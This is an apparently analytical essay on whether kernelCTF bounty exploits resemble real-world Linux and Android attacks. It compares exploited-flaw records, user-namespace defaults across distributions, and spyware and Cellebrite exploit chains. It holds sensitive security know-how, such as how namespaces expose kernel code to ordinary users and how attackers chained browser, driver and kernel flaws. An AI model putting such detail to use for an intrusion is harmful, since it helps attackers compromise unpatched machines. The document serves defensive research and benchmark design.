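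Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers. kernelCTF is less exposed to this problem because submitters need a working exploit to obtain the flag, but this requirement doesn't limit the number of working exploits they can submit.

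That number could be very large. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes one run of an AI system that found 948 Linux flaws an attacker could use for local privilege escalation. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built working root exploits for them for about $1,280 per flaw. By comparison, Pu and colleagues counted 116 kernelCTF cases released before November 24, 2025.

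If Google replaces the LTS kernel every two to four weeks and pays for one exploit per version, it pays for about 13 to 26 exploits a year on that target. At that pace, the program would take 36 to 73 years to get through 948 flaws. A team with such an AI system now has more flaws than the program has paid places, so the collection will increasingly depend on which exploit a team chooses to enter and how fast it can submit it.

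AI-made submissions could also bias the collection as a test of AI. If AI systems choose the flaws and write the exploits, the collection will tend to contain more of the flaws that AI systems are good at exploiting. A later AI system might then score higher than it would on similarly difficult flaws chosen by people. Pu and colleagues used cases from 2025 or earlier, so the bias is probably smaller there than it will be in future benchmarks.

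The kernel developers have changed their rules for reporting security bugs in response to AI. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reports that flaws found with AI are now handled publicly, with no period of secrecy. Pogorelec (2026), in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, dates the change to Linux 7.4. The developers reason that several people with AI tools often find the same flaw, so secrecy mostly delays the fix.

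This could reduce the number of zero-days in kernelCTF, because a flaw no longer counts as a zero-day once someone has reported it publicly. Under Google's early rules, a flaw also didn't count if the researcher had reported its details anywhere other than the kernel team's private security address. Researchers who find flaws with AI would have trouble following both sets of rules unless Google has changed its own.

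### From measuring defences to sampling threats

Google's stated goal is a "pipeline to analyze, experiment, measure, and build security mitigations", and many of the selection effects make sense for this purpose. Google learns more from a new technique than from the tenth use of an old one, and switching off io_uring helps it find the next weak point. The results also feed into its products. For example, Google Cloud's *Container-Optimized OS Release Notes* for autumn 2026 include a kernel fix labelled "KCTF".

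A sample of threats should reflect how often attackers use each kind of exploit. kernelCTF was never meant to provide such a sample, and its spreadsheet of submissions can't show those frequencies. The number of submissions is also a poor guide to the number of different exploits. Anand's submission was number 659, but the numbering includes attempts that, like Anand's, came after someone else had won.

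Researchers who turn the collection into a benchmark filter it further. Pu and colleagues kept 100 of the 116 cases, dropping those whose fix was not in the upstream kernel or whose vulnerable kernel would not start in their virtual machine. They chose kernelCTF because each of its flaws has a proven exploit, whereas general lists of Linux flaws include many that nobody has shown to be exploitable. This makes the collection well suited to testing whether an AI system can handle exploitable flaws, but it is not evidence that attackers exploit those flaws.

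For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues used kernelCTF's kernel images and put the AI system in a similar sandbox, where gaining root only inside a user namespace is not enough to read the flag. Testers can also switch KASLR and access to user namespaces on or off to measure how much each affects an AI system's success on the same flaw, which they can't learn from Google's list of winners.

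## Records of exploited flaws as a yardstick

Judging whether kernelCTF's exploits resemble attackers' exploits requires a list of the flaws attackers have used. Nobody has a complete list, and the best substitutes are public records kept by Google and the US government. Each record has its own rules about which flaws to include, so whether a bounty program's exploits look typical can depend on which record they are compared with.

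### How a flaw enters each record

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for undiscovered flaws, released a spreadsheet of exploited zero-days in May 2019 (Stone, 2020). It goes back to July 2014. According to Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"*, the spreadsheet covers flaws detected in real attacks before the public or the software's maker knew about them. It also includes leaked exploits that attackers had very probably used, such as those of the spyware company Hacking Team. It excludes flaws that attackers took up only after disclosure and, generally, flaws in products the team didn't study itself.

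Google later moved this work to its Threat Analysis Group, according to Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days*. That group is now part of the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which publishes the annual review by Charrier and colleagues. GTIG also includes flaws that attackers began exploiting between disclosure and a patch, and it covers a wider range of products.

The count depends heavily on the rules used. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days for 2022 using the spreadsheet. Charrier and colleagues counted between 60 and 100 for every year from 2021 to 2025, so their figure for 2022 must be at least 19 higher. Some of the gap may come from attacks that investigators discovered later.

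The mix of flaws differs too. Memory corruption accounted for 68% of the flaws in Project Zero's spreadsheet when it was introduced, but about 35% in GTIG's review of 2025, because business software and network equipment often have simpler flaws, such as a web page that passes an attacker's text to the system as a command. kernelCTF, where memory corruption dominates, looks more typical when compared with the early spreadsheet than with GTIG's review. Both percentages include flaws outside the kernel.

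The KEV catalog, by contrast, is meant to help US federal agencies decide what to patch first. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. It must have a CVE number (the standard identifier for publicly known flaws), there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update. A flaw can qualify whether the attack came before or after the patch.

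CISA also counts failed attempts, including attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines defenders use to observe attackers. It does not count research or demonstrations. A flaw exploited in a kernelCTF submission therefore can't enter the catalog unless an attacker also tries to exploit it on someone else's server, successfully or not.

For phones, the main public signal is a short note in Google's monthly Android security bulletins that a flaw "may be under limited, targeted exploitation". The Record's *Arm and Qualcomm zero-days quietly patched in this month's Android security updates* (2021) reports that Google added this note to four flaws some time after publishing that May's bulletin, but gave no details of the attacks. Those four flaws raised the number of Android zero-days since 2014 in Project Zero's spreadsheet from two to six.

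The bulletins also omit many flaws that matter on Android. Shehada and Qian built working Android exploits for 17 flaws in the upstream kernel, only three of which appeared in the bulletins during the study period. A flaw without an entry can't be marked as exploited, so its absence from the bulletins is weak evidence that attackers have left it alone.

Records of the same flaw can differ greatly in detail. CVE-2025-38352 is the flaw in Linux's timers that attackers combined with two others to take over Android phones. Google included the fix in its September 2025 updates after reports of limited, targeted exploitation, according to LinuxSecurity. CISA's entry describes a race condition with a high impact and doesn't mention phones. Readers didn't learn which other flaws the attackers had used with it until GTIG's review.

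### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Of the 90 zero-days that GTIG counted in 2025, 47 were in products for end users and 43 in products for businesses. Fifteen were in mobile operating systems, compared with nine in 2024 and 17 in 2023.

Google linked 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, as The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports. It attributed 18 to surveillance vendors and 15 to state espionage groups, and the remaining nine to criminals. These numbers include cases that Google considers only likely. The other 48 zero-days could belong to anyone, so each group's true share could be much larger than its attributed share. The table treats the likely attributions as correct and gives the lowest and highest share each group could have:

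| Attacker | Attributed zero-days | Lowest share of all 90 | Highest share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors | 18 | 20% | 73% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 17% | 70% |
| Criminals | 9 | 10% | 63% |

Surveillance vendors' lead over state groups is only three zero-days, and 48 are unattributed. The ranking could easily be wrong.

GTIG published its review in March 2026, so there is no count for all of 2026 yet. The KEV catalog is more current. *Kernel vulnerabilities*, a list of catalog entries from the computer-services company Premiere PC, shows nine Linux kernel flaws with patch deadlines in 2026 as of November 23. LinuxSecurity counted seven additions in 2025.

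Three of the nine have CVE numbers from 2018 or 2022, so they are far too old for kernelCTF's LTS target. But the date CISA adds a flaw to its catalog is a poor guide to when attackers used it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that CISA listed Copy Fail within days of its disclosure. CISA took more than seven years to add CVE-2018-14634. It usually doesn't say whether the attacks on an old flaw are recent.

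### How many flaws appear in both lists

Google and CISA both identify flaws by CVE number, so their lists can be matched. Premiere PC lists 13 Linux kernel entries. Four more appear elsewhere: one in The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025), one in the Western Australian government notice *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability* (WA SOC, 2025), and two in SecurityWeek's *CISA: Several Old Linux Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks*.

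As of November 23, 2026, researchers had used at least three of these 17 flaws against the kernels of kernelCTF or its predecessor, kCTF:

- CVE-2025-39682 is in the code that encrypts network connections. The researcher khoatran107, in *CVE-2025-39682 exploit on kernelCTF mitigation instance*, links it to two kernelCTF submissions, which count here as one flaw.
- CVE-2024-1086 is in the firewall code. The researcher who disclosed it wrote an exploit that works on kernelCTF's kernels as well as on Debian and Ubuntu.
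- CVE-2021-22555 is also in the firewall code. Andy Nguyen used it in 2021 to break out of a container in kCTF.

Four of the 17 have CVE numbers from 2010 to 2018, and Google's program began in 2020, so they can't have been bounty flaws. The other ten have no well-documented link to the program, though one may exist. The overlap is therefore between three and 13 of the 17, or 18% to 76%. The full catalog has more Linux kernel entries than these 17. LinuxSecurity counted seven in 2025, and only four of the 17 date from that year.

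Conversely, most of the 116 kernelCTF cases that Pu and colleagues counted are probably not in the catalog. At seven additions a year, some of them flaws older than kernelCTF, CISA could have listed only a small share of those cases.

A match doesn't show that researchers and attackers chose the same flaw independently. CrowdStrike's *Active Exploitation Observed for Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (CVE-2024-1086)* (2024) reports no evidence of attacks when the flaw became public in January 2024. The researcher published an exploit in March, and by early June CrowdStrike had seen attackers using the flaw and CISA had listed it.

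The exploit for CVE-2021-22555 was public for four years before CISA listed the flaw. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that Red Hat mentioned "known public exploits" when it acknowledged the attacks on CVE-2025-39682.

Attackers may have copied the researchers in all three cases. If so, the overlap is good evidence that published bounty exploits are useful to attackers, but much weaker evidence that the program predicts which flaws attackers would find and exploit on their own.

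Matches with Project Zero's spreadsheet should be rarer, because it excludes flaws that attackers began using only after disclosure, including any they learned about from a published bounty exploit. A flaw could be on both lists if attackers used it first and a researcher then exploited it on Google's machine before the fix arrived there, or if both found it at about the same time. This overlap would probably be small even if bounty researchers and attackers had identical skills and interests.

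### Which way the biases push

Project Zero describes each entry in its spreadsheet as a "failure-case for an attacker", since an attack enters the record only when someone catches it. Nobody knows what fraction of attacks are caught, and Project Zero expects the fraction to differ substantially between phones and desktop computers. Project Zero therefore advises against using the spreadsheet to compare platforms.

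Records of exploited flaws can miss careful attackers, who are harder to catch. Browser flaws fell below 10% of the exploited flaws GTIG counted in 2025. Charrier and colleagues credit better browser defences but also think attackers have become better at hiding. They suspect that flaws in network edge devices are undercounted too, because most of these devices can't run the security software that would reveal an intrusion.

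A criminal who tries a public exploit on thousands of servers is much more likely to end up in a record than a spyware company that attacks a few chosen people. This probably makes kernelCTF look more representative than it is, since mass attacks on servers often use flaws that researchers have published. The bias could also go the other way, because state groups might be using unrecorded zero-days in the upstream kernel that closely resemble the best kernelCTF submissions.

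CISA's catalog also makes kernelCTF look more representative of real attacks than it is, because it lists flaws by vendor and product. A flaw in a chip maker's driver usually appears under the chip maker's name, so an overlap count limited to "Linux Kernel" entries leaves out most of the phone code that Google's virtual machines can't include.

Exploit chains cause a different problem, because counting flaws understates how much the attackers who use them depend on kernel exploits. Suppose a phone attack needs one flaw in the browser, one in a graphics library and one in the kernel. If investigators recover all three, the kernel accounts for only a third of the flaws, even though the attack needs a kernel exploit every time. If they recover only the browser exploit, the kernel's share is zero.

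Counting flaws instead of chains also makes trends hard to interpret. Charrier and colleagues say the rise in mobile zero-days from nine to 15 was likely due in part to longer chains and to researchers recovering more of each chain. The number of separate attacks may therefore have grown much less than the number of flaws. Counting chains would be better, but that requires knowing which flaws attackers used together, and CISA rarely provides this information.

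CISA's entries are generally too brief to distinguish between kinds of attacker. Of the 13 on Premiere PC's list, two are marked as used in ransomware attacks, and none of the others identifies an attacker. Fragnesia, a flaw similar in effect to Copy Fail, entered the catalog on October 28, 2026. FORSMILE's *【緊急】Linuxカーネル「Fragnesia」CVE-2026-46300* (2026), a Japanese technology blog's report, notes that CISA did not say how many attacks there were, when they happened or who carried them out. CISA said that an attacker could combine Fragnesia with two flaws in the web language PHP to run commands as root, but it did not say whether anyone had done so.

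For some old kernel flaws in CISA's catalog, SecurityWeek found no public reports of attacks. CISA has confirmed to SecurityWeek that attackers exploited every flaw in the catalog in real attacks, so the evidence exists but outsiders can't examine it.

Even sorting the entries by type of flaw is difficult. CISA classifies Fragnesia as a failure to initialize a variable, while Red Hat classifies it as a flaw that lets the attacker choose where to write. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because one concerns the programmer's mistake and the other its effect. But the researcher's choice of label could change the result of a comparison with kernelCTF.

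### Using a record to weight a benchmark

The weighted sum uses the share of attacks aimed at each kind of target. The records can't directly supply that share because they list each flaw once, no matter how often attackers use it. If attackers use one flaw in 1,000 attacks and ten others in one attack each, the first flaw accounts for 99% of the attacks but only one of 11 entries, or 9%. The problem is worse in the KEV catalog, where a failed attempt on a honeypot counts as much as a year of break-ins.

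The records are better at showing that attackers use a type of flaw than at showing how often they use it. If Android bulletins repeatedly report attacks on graphics drivers, a benchmark without graphics drivers is missing something attackers use, though nobody can calculate exactly how much. A benchmark that leaves out years-old flaws like those in the KEV catalog has the same problem.

Different records also suit different attackers. GTIG's review is the better guide to surveillance vendors because it attributes some attacks and describes some exploit chains, while the KEV catalog is the better guide to attacks on servers that lack old patches. Combining the two would produce a set of weights that match no real attacker and depend mostly on how many flaws each record contains.

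Researchers could also build test tasks from the recorded flaws themselves, but this would take much more work than using bounty exploits. For each kernelCTF task, Wang and colleagues had the exact kernel, its build settings, a working exploit and a written explanation. They used people and AI agents to cut the exploit down to an input that only triggers the flaw. An entry in the KEV catalog contains little more than a short description and a deadline for patching.

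Project Zero's spreadsheet is a more practical starting point because 86% of the flaws it listed had a published technical analysis when the team introduced it. But an AI system may have been trained on those analyses, just as it may have been trained on kernelCTF's published explanations.

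## Kernel flaws that need unprivileged user namespaces

An attacker can exploit a kernel flaw only by getting the kernel to run the faulty code. Linux reserves much of its code for administrators, and many bounty exploits reach that code through user namespaces, isolated environments in which an ordinary program has administrator powers. Only some systems let any program create a user namespace, so an exploit can work on one machine and fail on another with the same flaw.

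### How a namespace opens up more of the kernel

Linux splits root's powers into separate permissions called capabilities. One covers network administration, such as changing firewall rules. Another lets a program build raw network packets, and a broader one includes mounting filesystems. An ordinary program normally has none of them.

A program can gain capabilities by creating a new user namespace. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model* in the kernel documentation, an unprivileged user (one without administrator powers) has every capability inside a namespace they create. The kernel still blocks actions that would affect the rest of the machine, such as changing the clock, loading extra kernel code or mounting a disk.

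Next, the program creates a private network that belongs to the namespace. The kernel lets it write firewall rules there and control the order in which packets leave, because this doesn't affect anyone else's connections. The program can also create a private list of mounted filesystems and add certain types of filesystem that don't need a disk.

The namespace has its own network and mounts, but the kernel code that manages them also serves the machine's real administrator and uses the same kernel memory for both. If a program inside the namespace triggers a use-after-free in that code, it can corrupt data that the whole system depends on and become root outside the namespace too.

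Linux has let ordinary users create user namespaces since version 3.8, released in February 2013. An advisory by the security company Qualys, on the mailing-list archive Openwall (2025), quotes an assessment that this change exposed many interfaces that had received little security scrutiny. Mistakes in administrator-only code used to matter less, because anyone who could trigger them already controlled the machine. This helps explain why bounty researchers find so many flaws in that code. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a kernelCTF exploit for a flaw in the raw-packet code that affected Linux 2.6.12 to 6.15, about 20 years of releases. The exploit needs a capability that an ordinary user can get from a user namespace.

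### How many bounty exploits depend on it

Google expects kernelCTF researchers to document whether and why their exploits use namespaces, but there seems to be no published count. The closest figure is for the predecessor program, kCTF. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, cites a Google finding that 44% of exploits needed unprivileged user namespaces, and attributes it to the program review that Google (2023) published that June. The 44% can't be a share of all 42 exploits Google had collected, because 18 would be 43% and 19 would be 45%. Google may have counted only the past year's submissions, as it did for io_uring.

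The share may well have risen after that. Ordinary programs can use io_uring without a namespace, so disabling it on the LTS target removed a popular alternative. *More Bang for Your Bug*, a 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference talk about kernelCTF, outlines a typical exploit in nine steps, the first of which is to create a new namespace to reach the vulnerable code. However, Google also offered a bonus for exploits that avoid namespaces, which would tend to lower the share.

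The current LTS target has user namespaces turned off, so no winning exploit on it should need one. A benchmark made from older submissions could contain many more exploits that need a namespace than one made only from the newest LTS winners.

### Where the route is open

OVSwrap, a flaw from July 2026, is in the kernel's code for Open vSwitch, which connects virtual machines and containers to networks. An ordinary user can reach this code by creating private user and network namespaces, even if nobody has set up a virtual switch on the machine (The Hacker News, 2026). Manizada (2026) disclosed the flaw in *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)* and tried to exploit it on dozens of Linux systems. The results, on Openwall (2026), provide an unusually broad check of current defaults because they show which systems allowed the namespaces that the exploit needed.

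Debian, Fedora, Amazon Linux 2023 and close relatives of Red Hat Enterprise Linux allowed unprivileged user namespaces. OVSwrap failed on Oracle Linux only because its standard images lacked the Open vSwitch code, so the failure doesn't show that Oracle blocks these namespaces.

Ubuntu is stricter. It introduced a restriction on unprivileged user namespaces in version 23.10 and enabled it by default in 24.04. The restriction uses AppArmor, a Linux security system that uses profiles to define what programs may do. As a message on Openwall (2024) explains, programs without their own profile get a default one that denies them administrator powers inside a namespace.

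Some programs need those powers, so Ubuntu exempts them. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* gives the desktop's file manager as an example. In March 2025 Qualys described three ways to use such exemptions to get around the restriction. More than a year later, Manizada still got around it on Ubuntu 24.04. The default settings on Ubuntu 26.04 stopped the exploit, including on the kernels that Ubuntu makes for the large cloud services.

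Many containers also have settings that block the creation of user namespaces, but some allow it. Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* reports that an unprivileged container on EKS, Amazon's managed container service, could reach 8 of 40 tested kernel operations without user namespaces and 27 with them. Edera sells container isolation and chose the 40 operations, so the size of the increase is only a rough guide.

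Blocking namespaces doesn't remove every administrator power from a container either. Discussing another kernel flaw in August 2026, Fourier (2026) points out that Docker, a widely used container tool, lets containers build raw network packets by default. This permission was enough to exploit the flaw and escape the container without creating a separate network namespace.

Google's Container-Optimized OS (COS) evidently allowed user namespaces when Google wrote the early kernelCTF rules, since the COS target accepted exploits that used them. Some containers on GKE nodes may still have been unable to create them, because operators can restrict containers further.

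Android apps probably can't use this route. Liu (2025), in *selftests/filesystems/binderfs*, proposed skipping some tests of Android's communication code on kernels built without user namespaces, but this doesn't show whether phones ship with such kernels. Shehada and Qian provide better evidence that apps can reach much less of the kernel. Of 10,301 upstream flaws, they kept 1,233 (12%) after removing those in code that apps certainly couldn't reach and those whose descriptions mentioned needing administrator privileges.

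Later checks left 152 flaws to try on virtual Android devices. AI agents failed to trigger 114 of them from an app, and permission limits caused over 60% of those failures. An AI model had already checked that none of the 152 needed special permissions, so reading the code makes it easy to overestimate what an app can reach. Not all of these permission limits concern user namespaces.

The table gives each system's default. Manizada didn't test ChromeOS, Google's laptop operating system, and there seems to be no comparable public test of it.

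| System | Can an ordinary program get the extra powers? | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 | Yes | Openwall | July 2026 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 | Restricted, but Manizada got around it | Openwall | July 2026 |
| Ubuntu 26.04, including cloud kernels | No | Openwall | July 2026 |
| Debian 12 and 13 | Yes | Openwall | July 2026 |
| AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux and CentOS Stream 9 and 10 (relatives of Red Hat Enterprise Linux) | Yes | Openwall | July 2026 |
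| Fedora 42 to 44 | Yes | Openwall | July 2026 |
| Amazon Linux 2023 | Yes | Openwall | July 2026 |
| Container-Optimized OS | Yes, on kernelCTF's copy | Google | Early kernelCTF rules |
| Container on Amazon EKS | Yes, in one test | Edera | Undated, on Linux 6.18 |
| Docker container | Raw packets, with no namespace needed | Fourier | August 2026 |
| Android app | Probably not | Shehada and Qian | November 2026 |
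| ChromeOS | Unknown | None found | – |

### A worked example from 2026

These defaults matter for CVE-2026-53264, which Lee Jia Jie found with AI help during an internship at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs. It was Lee's first work on the Linux kernel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. An AI system called KyleBot independently reported the same flaw in May 2026.

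The flaw is in traffic control, the part of the kernel that controls whether, when and in what order network packets leave. An administrator sets up filters to match certain packets, and actions for the kernel to perform on those packets. One thread can look up an action just as another deletes it. The kernel frees the action's memory without waiting for the lookup to finish, which leaves the first thread with the address of freed memory.

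STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* describes how Lee first triggered the flaw with requests that require network-administrator powers over the real machine, which ordinary users lack. Requests to create and delete filters reach the same faulty code, but for those the kernel accepts administrator powers inside a namespace. An ordinary user could therefore use the flaw to become root.

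The attacker also needs an account or a running program on the machine, and an unpatched kernel that includes two optional traffic-control features. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53264* (2026), a record by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists affected versions from 4.14 onwards and gives June 25 as the publication date. Lee's exploit became public a month later, so anyone who had updated promptly was already safe.

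Lee wrote the exploit for a CentOS Stream 9 desktop. A malicious program installed on such a machine could have taken full control of it without an administrator password. The installation image from July 6, 11 days after the flaw became public, still seemed vulnerable. Debian users could also have been at risk if their kernels included the two features, but an attacker would have had to adapt the exploit because it relied on addresses in one kernel.

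Corgea, a security company, lists self-hosted build servers, lab systems and container hosts among the exposed machines. One user of such a server could exploit the flaw to take over everyone else's work. A criminal who broke into a web application might also be able to exploit it, unless the administrator had stopped the application from creating namespaces.

The default settings of Ubuntu 26.04 should have blocked the attack, because they deny it the privileges it needs. A remote attacker who couldn't run a program on the machine could not have used it, and an Android app probably couldn't have either. The exploit would also have failed on kernelCTF's current LTS target. Google's newest collection can therefore miss flaws that are exploitable on ordinary desktops, even though the older one contains many that aren't exploitable on phones.

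### Why many machines leave the feature on

Needing user namespaces doesn't make an exploit unrealistic, because many useful programs depend on them. Debian cites Flatpak, which installs desktop apps, and the game platform Steam. Another example is a library that opens images in a sandbox so that a malicious image can't harm the rest of the system. Turning user namespaces off would remove this protection.

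Developers have a further reason to keep unprivileged user namespaces enabled, because rootless containers, which a user can run without administrator rights, need them. A commenter on Red Hat's *Bug 2513343 (CVE-2026-68138)* (2026), which records another traffic-control flaw, warns that disabling namespaces system-wide breaks these containers. Developers' machines and build servers are therefore among the places where this route is most likely to be open.

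Administrators can use more selective controls. In *selinux*, Lawler describes user namespaces as a sandboxing feature that is often the first step in a privilege escalation, and adds a permission that restricts which programs may create them. This helps administrators who know which of their programs need namespaces, but that is harder to know on a shared machine where hundreds of people run their own software. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research institutions, warned its security contacts about OVSwrap the day after its disclosure.

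Attackers have also used a flaw of this kind. CVE-2024-1086, the firewall flaw that CrowdStrike saw in real attacks, requires network-administrator powers in a namespace, according to a message on Openwall. Bounty exploits that need namespaces therefore represent some attacks on servers and desktops reasonably well. They are poor examples of the code that a spyware company can reach on phones. Some of the skill could still carry over, because controlling what replaces a freed object is difficult with or without a namespace, which is itself easy to create.

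Google's bonus for avoiding namespaces makes part of the collection more relevant to phones. GhostLock needed no namespace on kernelCTF, and Shehada and Qian's agents also exploited it from an ordinary app on Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. A server exploit that avoids namespaces can still fail on a phone, since Android blocks apps from many other parts of the kernel, but avoiding them removes one clear reason for failure. A benchmark would therefore be more informative about phones if testers separately reported the tasks that need a namespace.

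## The kernel stage in documented spyware attacks on Android

Spyware attackers, unlike kernelCTF researchers, usually need other exploits before they can attack a phone's kernel. Investigators have recovered parts of several spyware attacks since 2020. These parts show what the attackers had already achieved before attacking the kernel and what they still needed to gain by attacking it.

### A malicious app for Samsung phones

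*A Very Powerful Clipboard* (Stone, 2022) analyses part of a late-2020 exploit chain for Samsung phones. Google believes the chain belonged to a surveillance vendor, which Stone doesn't name, and that the vendor was probably still testing it. Google never obtained the app that would have carried the exploits, or the spyware that the exploits would have installed.

The attack started from inside an app, so it needed no browser exploit. The first flaw was in a clipboard service that Samsung had added to Android. The service had high privileges and didn't check which app was making a request, so any app could use it to open files that Android normally protects. The attackers used this flaw to make one of Samsung's preinstalled apps load their code. This gave them the privileges of Android's "system" user, which can do much more than an ordinary app but much less than root.

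The kernel stage used two more flaws. The first was that Samsung's software copied the kernel's log to a file that too many apps could read. The attackers triggered a kernel warning and used the kernel addresses in the copied log to get past KASLR. The second, a use-after-free bug in Samsung's display driver, then let them read and write kernel memory, so they could become root and loosen SELinux's rules.

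All three flaws were in Samsung's own additions, so no kernelCTF exploit could have used them. Two were logic flaws. The display-driver exploit most resembles a bounty exploit because the attackers had to control what replaced a freed object. But they reached the driver through the clipboard flaw, which they used four times, at least once at every stage. An attacker with only the driver bug would have needed another way to reach the driver.

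### Two attacks that began with a text message

One of the most complete public accounts concerns an attack that Google found in December 2022. Lecigne (2023), in *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms*, describes how the attackers sent one-time links by text message to phones in the United Arab Emirates. Opening the link in Samsung's browser set off four main steps:

1. A zero-day in Chrome's engine, which Samsung's browser uses, let the attackers run code in the renderer.
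2. A second Chrome flaw got them out of the browser's sandbox. Google had fixed it in August 2022, but Samsung's browser still had it.
3. A flaw in the kernel driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips gave them the privileges of the system user. Arm had fixed it in January 2022, but Samsung's phones lacked the fix.
4. A zero-day in the Linux kernel's sound code let them read and write kernel memory.

Two more zero-days revealed kernel addresses, bringing the total to six known flaws. Finally, the attackers installed spyware that captured data from chat apps and browsers.

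*Analyzing a Modern In-the-wild Android Exploit* (Jenkins, 2023) explains the fourth step. Linux has separate code for requests from older, 32-bit programs. In 2017, developers moved a lock that kept simultaneous operations on the phone's sound controls from interfering with each other, which left the 32-bit code without it. The attackers could then make the kernel free a sound control's memory while the kernel was still using it.

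In March 2021, a routine change to upstream Linux fixed the half of the flaw that the attackers exploited 21 months later. Nobody recognised the change as a security fix, so it never reached Android's kernel. A researcher who studied only the newest upstream kernel in 2022 would have missed that half of the flaw, even though it came from upstream code.

The attack is also hard to classify as "upstream" or "vendor". The sound flaw doesn't depend on the graphics chip, but the attackers used a feature of the Mali graphics driver to put their own data where the freed object had been, and a flaw in the same driver to learn kernel addresses. On a server without that driver, they would have needed other methods for both. Their first write primitive was unreliable because each use depended on winning a race, so they used it to build a reliable one.

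The link led to a page identical to one in Heliconia, a set of attack tools made by the spyware company Variston. Lecigne concludes from this only that the attacker may be a customer or partner of Variston, or may otherwise work closely with it.

A month earlier, Google had found text messages that led people in Italy, Malaysia and Kazakhstan to a shorter chain. It used one flaw in Chrome, a second in Chrome's graphics code to escape the sandbox, and a third in Arm's graphics driver. Arm had fixed the driver in August, but phone makers were slow to pass on the fix.

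Lecigne does not attribute this attack to a company. The iPhone version used the same technique as exploits by Cytrox, a company linked to the Predator spyware. But Lecigne suspects that surveillance vendors share exploits and techniques, which would make such similarities weak evidence of who is responsible.

### Intellexa's exploits

The US government has sanctioned Intellexa, the company best known for Predator spyware, but Intellexa's customers continue to attack phones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified* reports that Google has linked at least 15 of the 70 zero-days it has documented since 2021 to Intellexa.

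Google's *Sanctioned but Still Spying* (December 2025) describes Intellexa's methods. According to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025), the attackers mostly send one-time links through encrypted messaging apps. A few customers use malicious advertisements to identify target phones and redirect them to Intellexa's servers.

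Google also listed Intellexa's zero-days by role, in a table that Red Hot Cyber's *Intellexa Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities with Spyware* (2025) reproduces. One, CVE-2024-4610, is in the Mali kernel driver. Another, CVE-2025-48543, was used both to escape the sandbox and to gain privileges, but it isn't in the kernel.

Charrier and colleagues say this second flaw is in the Android Runtime, the system that runs apps' code. Attackers who controlled Chrome's renderer hid a malicious object in a notification and took over a service with system privileges. In the 2022 Samsung browser attack, the attackers had used two flaws to get that far from the renderer, one of them in a kernel driver. It's unclear whether Intellexa's customers then also exploited the kernel, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones they used together.

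Investigators can sometimes identify Predator spyware without recovering any exploit. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025) describes a link that a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received over WhatsApp in summer 2025. Amnesty attributes the link to Predator partly because of how the infection server behaved.

Exploit code alone can be poor evidence of who carried out an attack, even when it is good evidence of who developed the exploit. Whittaker (2024), in *NSO and Intellexa spyware exploits allegedly being weaponised by Russian government hackers*, reports that Google found Russian state hackers using exploits "identical or strikingly similar" to earlier ones by the spyware companies Intellexa and NSO Group. Google didn't know how the hackers had acquired them.

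### Two chains from Google's 2025 review

Charrier and colleagues describe two exploit chains that went through Chrome's renderer and a graphics library. The one for phones with Mali chips ended in CVE-2025-38352, an upstream timer flaw, and the one for phones with Qualcomm chips ended in CVE-2023-33106, a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics driver. So attackers who get that far into a phone may exploit either upstream or vendor code. Their review doesn't name anyone responsible for either chain.

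An upstream kernel exploit might work on many kinds of phone, but these graphics libraries are specific to one chip maker. To attack phones with different chips, the attackers would need another sandbox escape for each make of chip, or a more general one. General escapes may be getting rarer. All the browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed for 2025 depended on a particular operating system or type of hardware, and none exploited a flaw in the sandbox itself.

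The attackers may have used the Qualcomm kernel flaw after it was already public. Its CVE number is from 2023 and the graphics library flaw's number is from 2025, so they may have combined an old kernel flaw with a new sandbox escape. But the review gives no date for the attack, and the chain could be older than both fixes.

For many other attacks, only one part of the exploit chain is public. SecurityWeek's *Google Warns of Samsung Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild*, for example, reports that attackers exploited a use-after-free bug in a driver for Samsung's mobile processors as part of a chain. Samsung patched the bug in October 2024.

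### A locked phone and a USB cable

The Israeli company Cellebrite sells tools that police use to extract data from phones in their possession. Police often have to get past a lock screen, but they don't need to break in over the internet. Amnesty International's *Cellebrite zero-day exploit used to target phone of Serbian student activist* (2025) reconstructs one such attack from the logs of a Samsung Galaxy A32. The owner switched the phone off and handed it over at a Belgrade police station on December 25, 2024. Someone connected Cellebrite's equipment to it at 8:24 that evening, had root by 8:28 and unlocked the screen by 8:37.

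The equipment posed as a series of USB accessories, including a webcam, two sound cards, a touch pad and a mouse. Even on a locked phone, the kernel chooses a driver for each accessory by its identification number, and some old accessories have their own code. Google's researchers found three flaws that Cellebrite had probably exploited this way. Two, in the webcam and sound code, let the attacker corrupt kernel memory. The third, in the touch pad code, leaked kernel memory.

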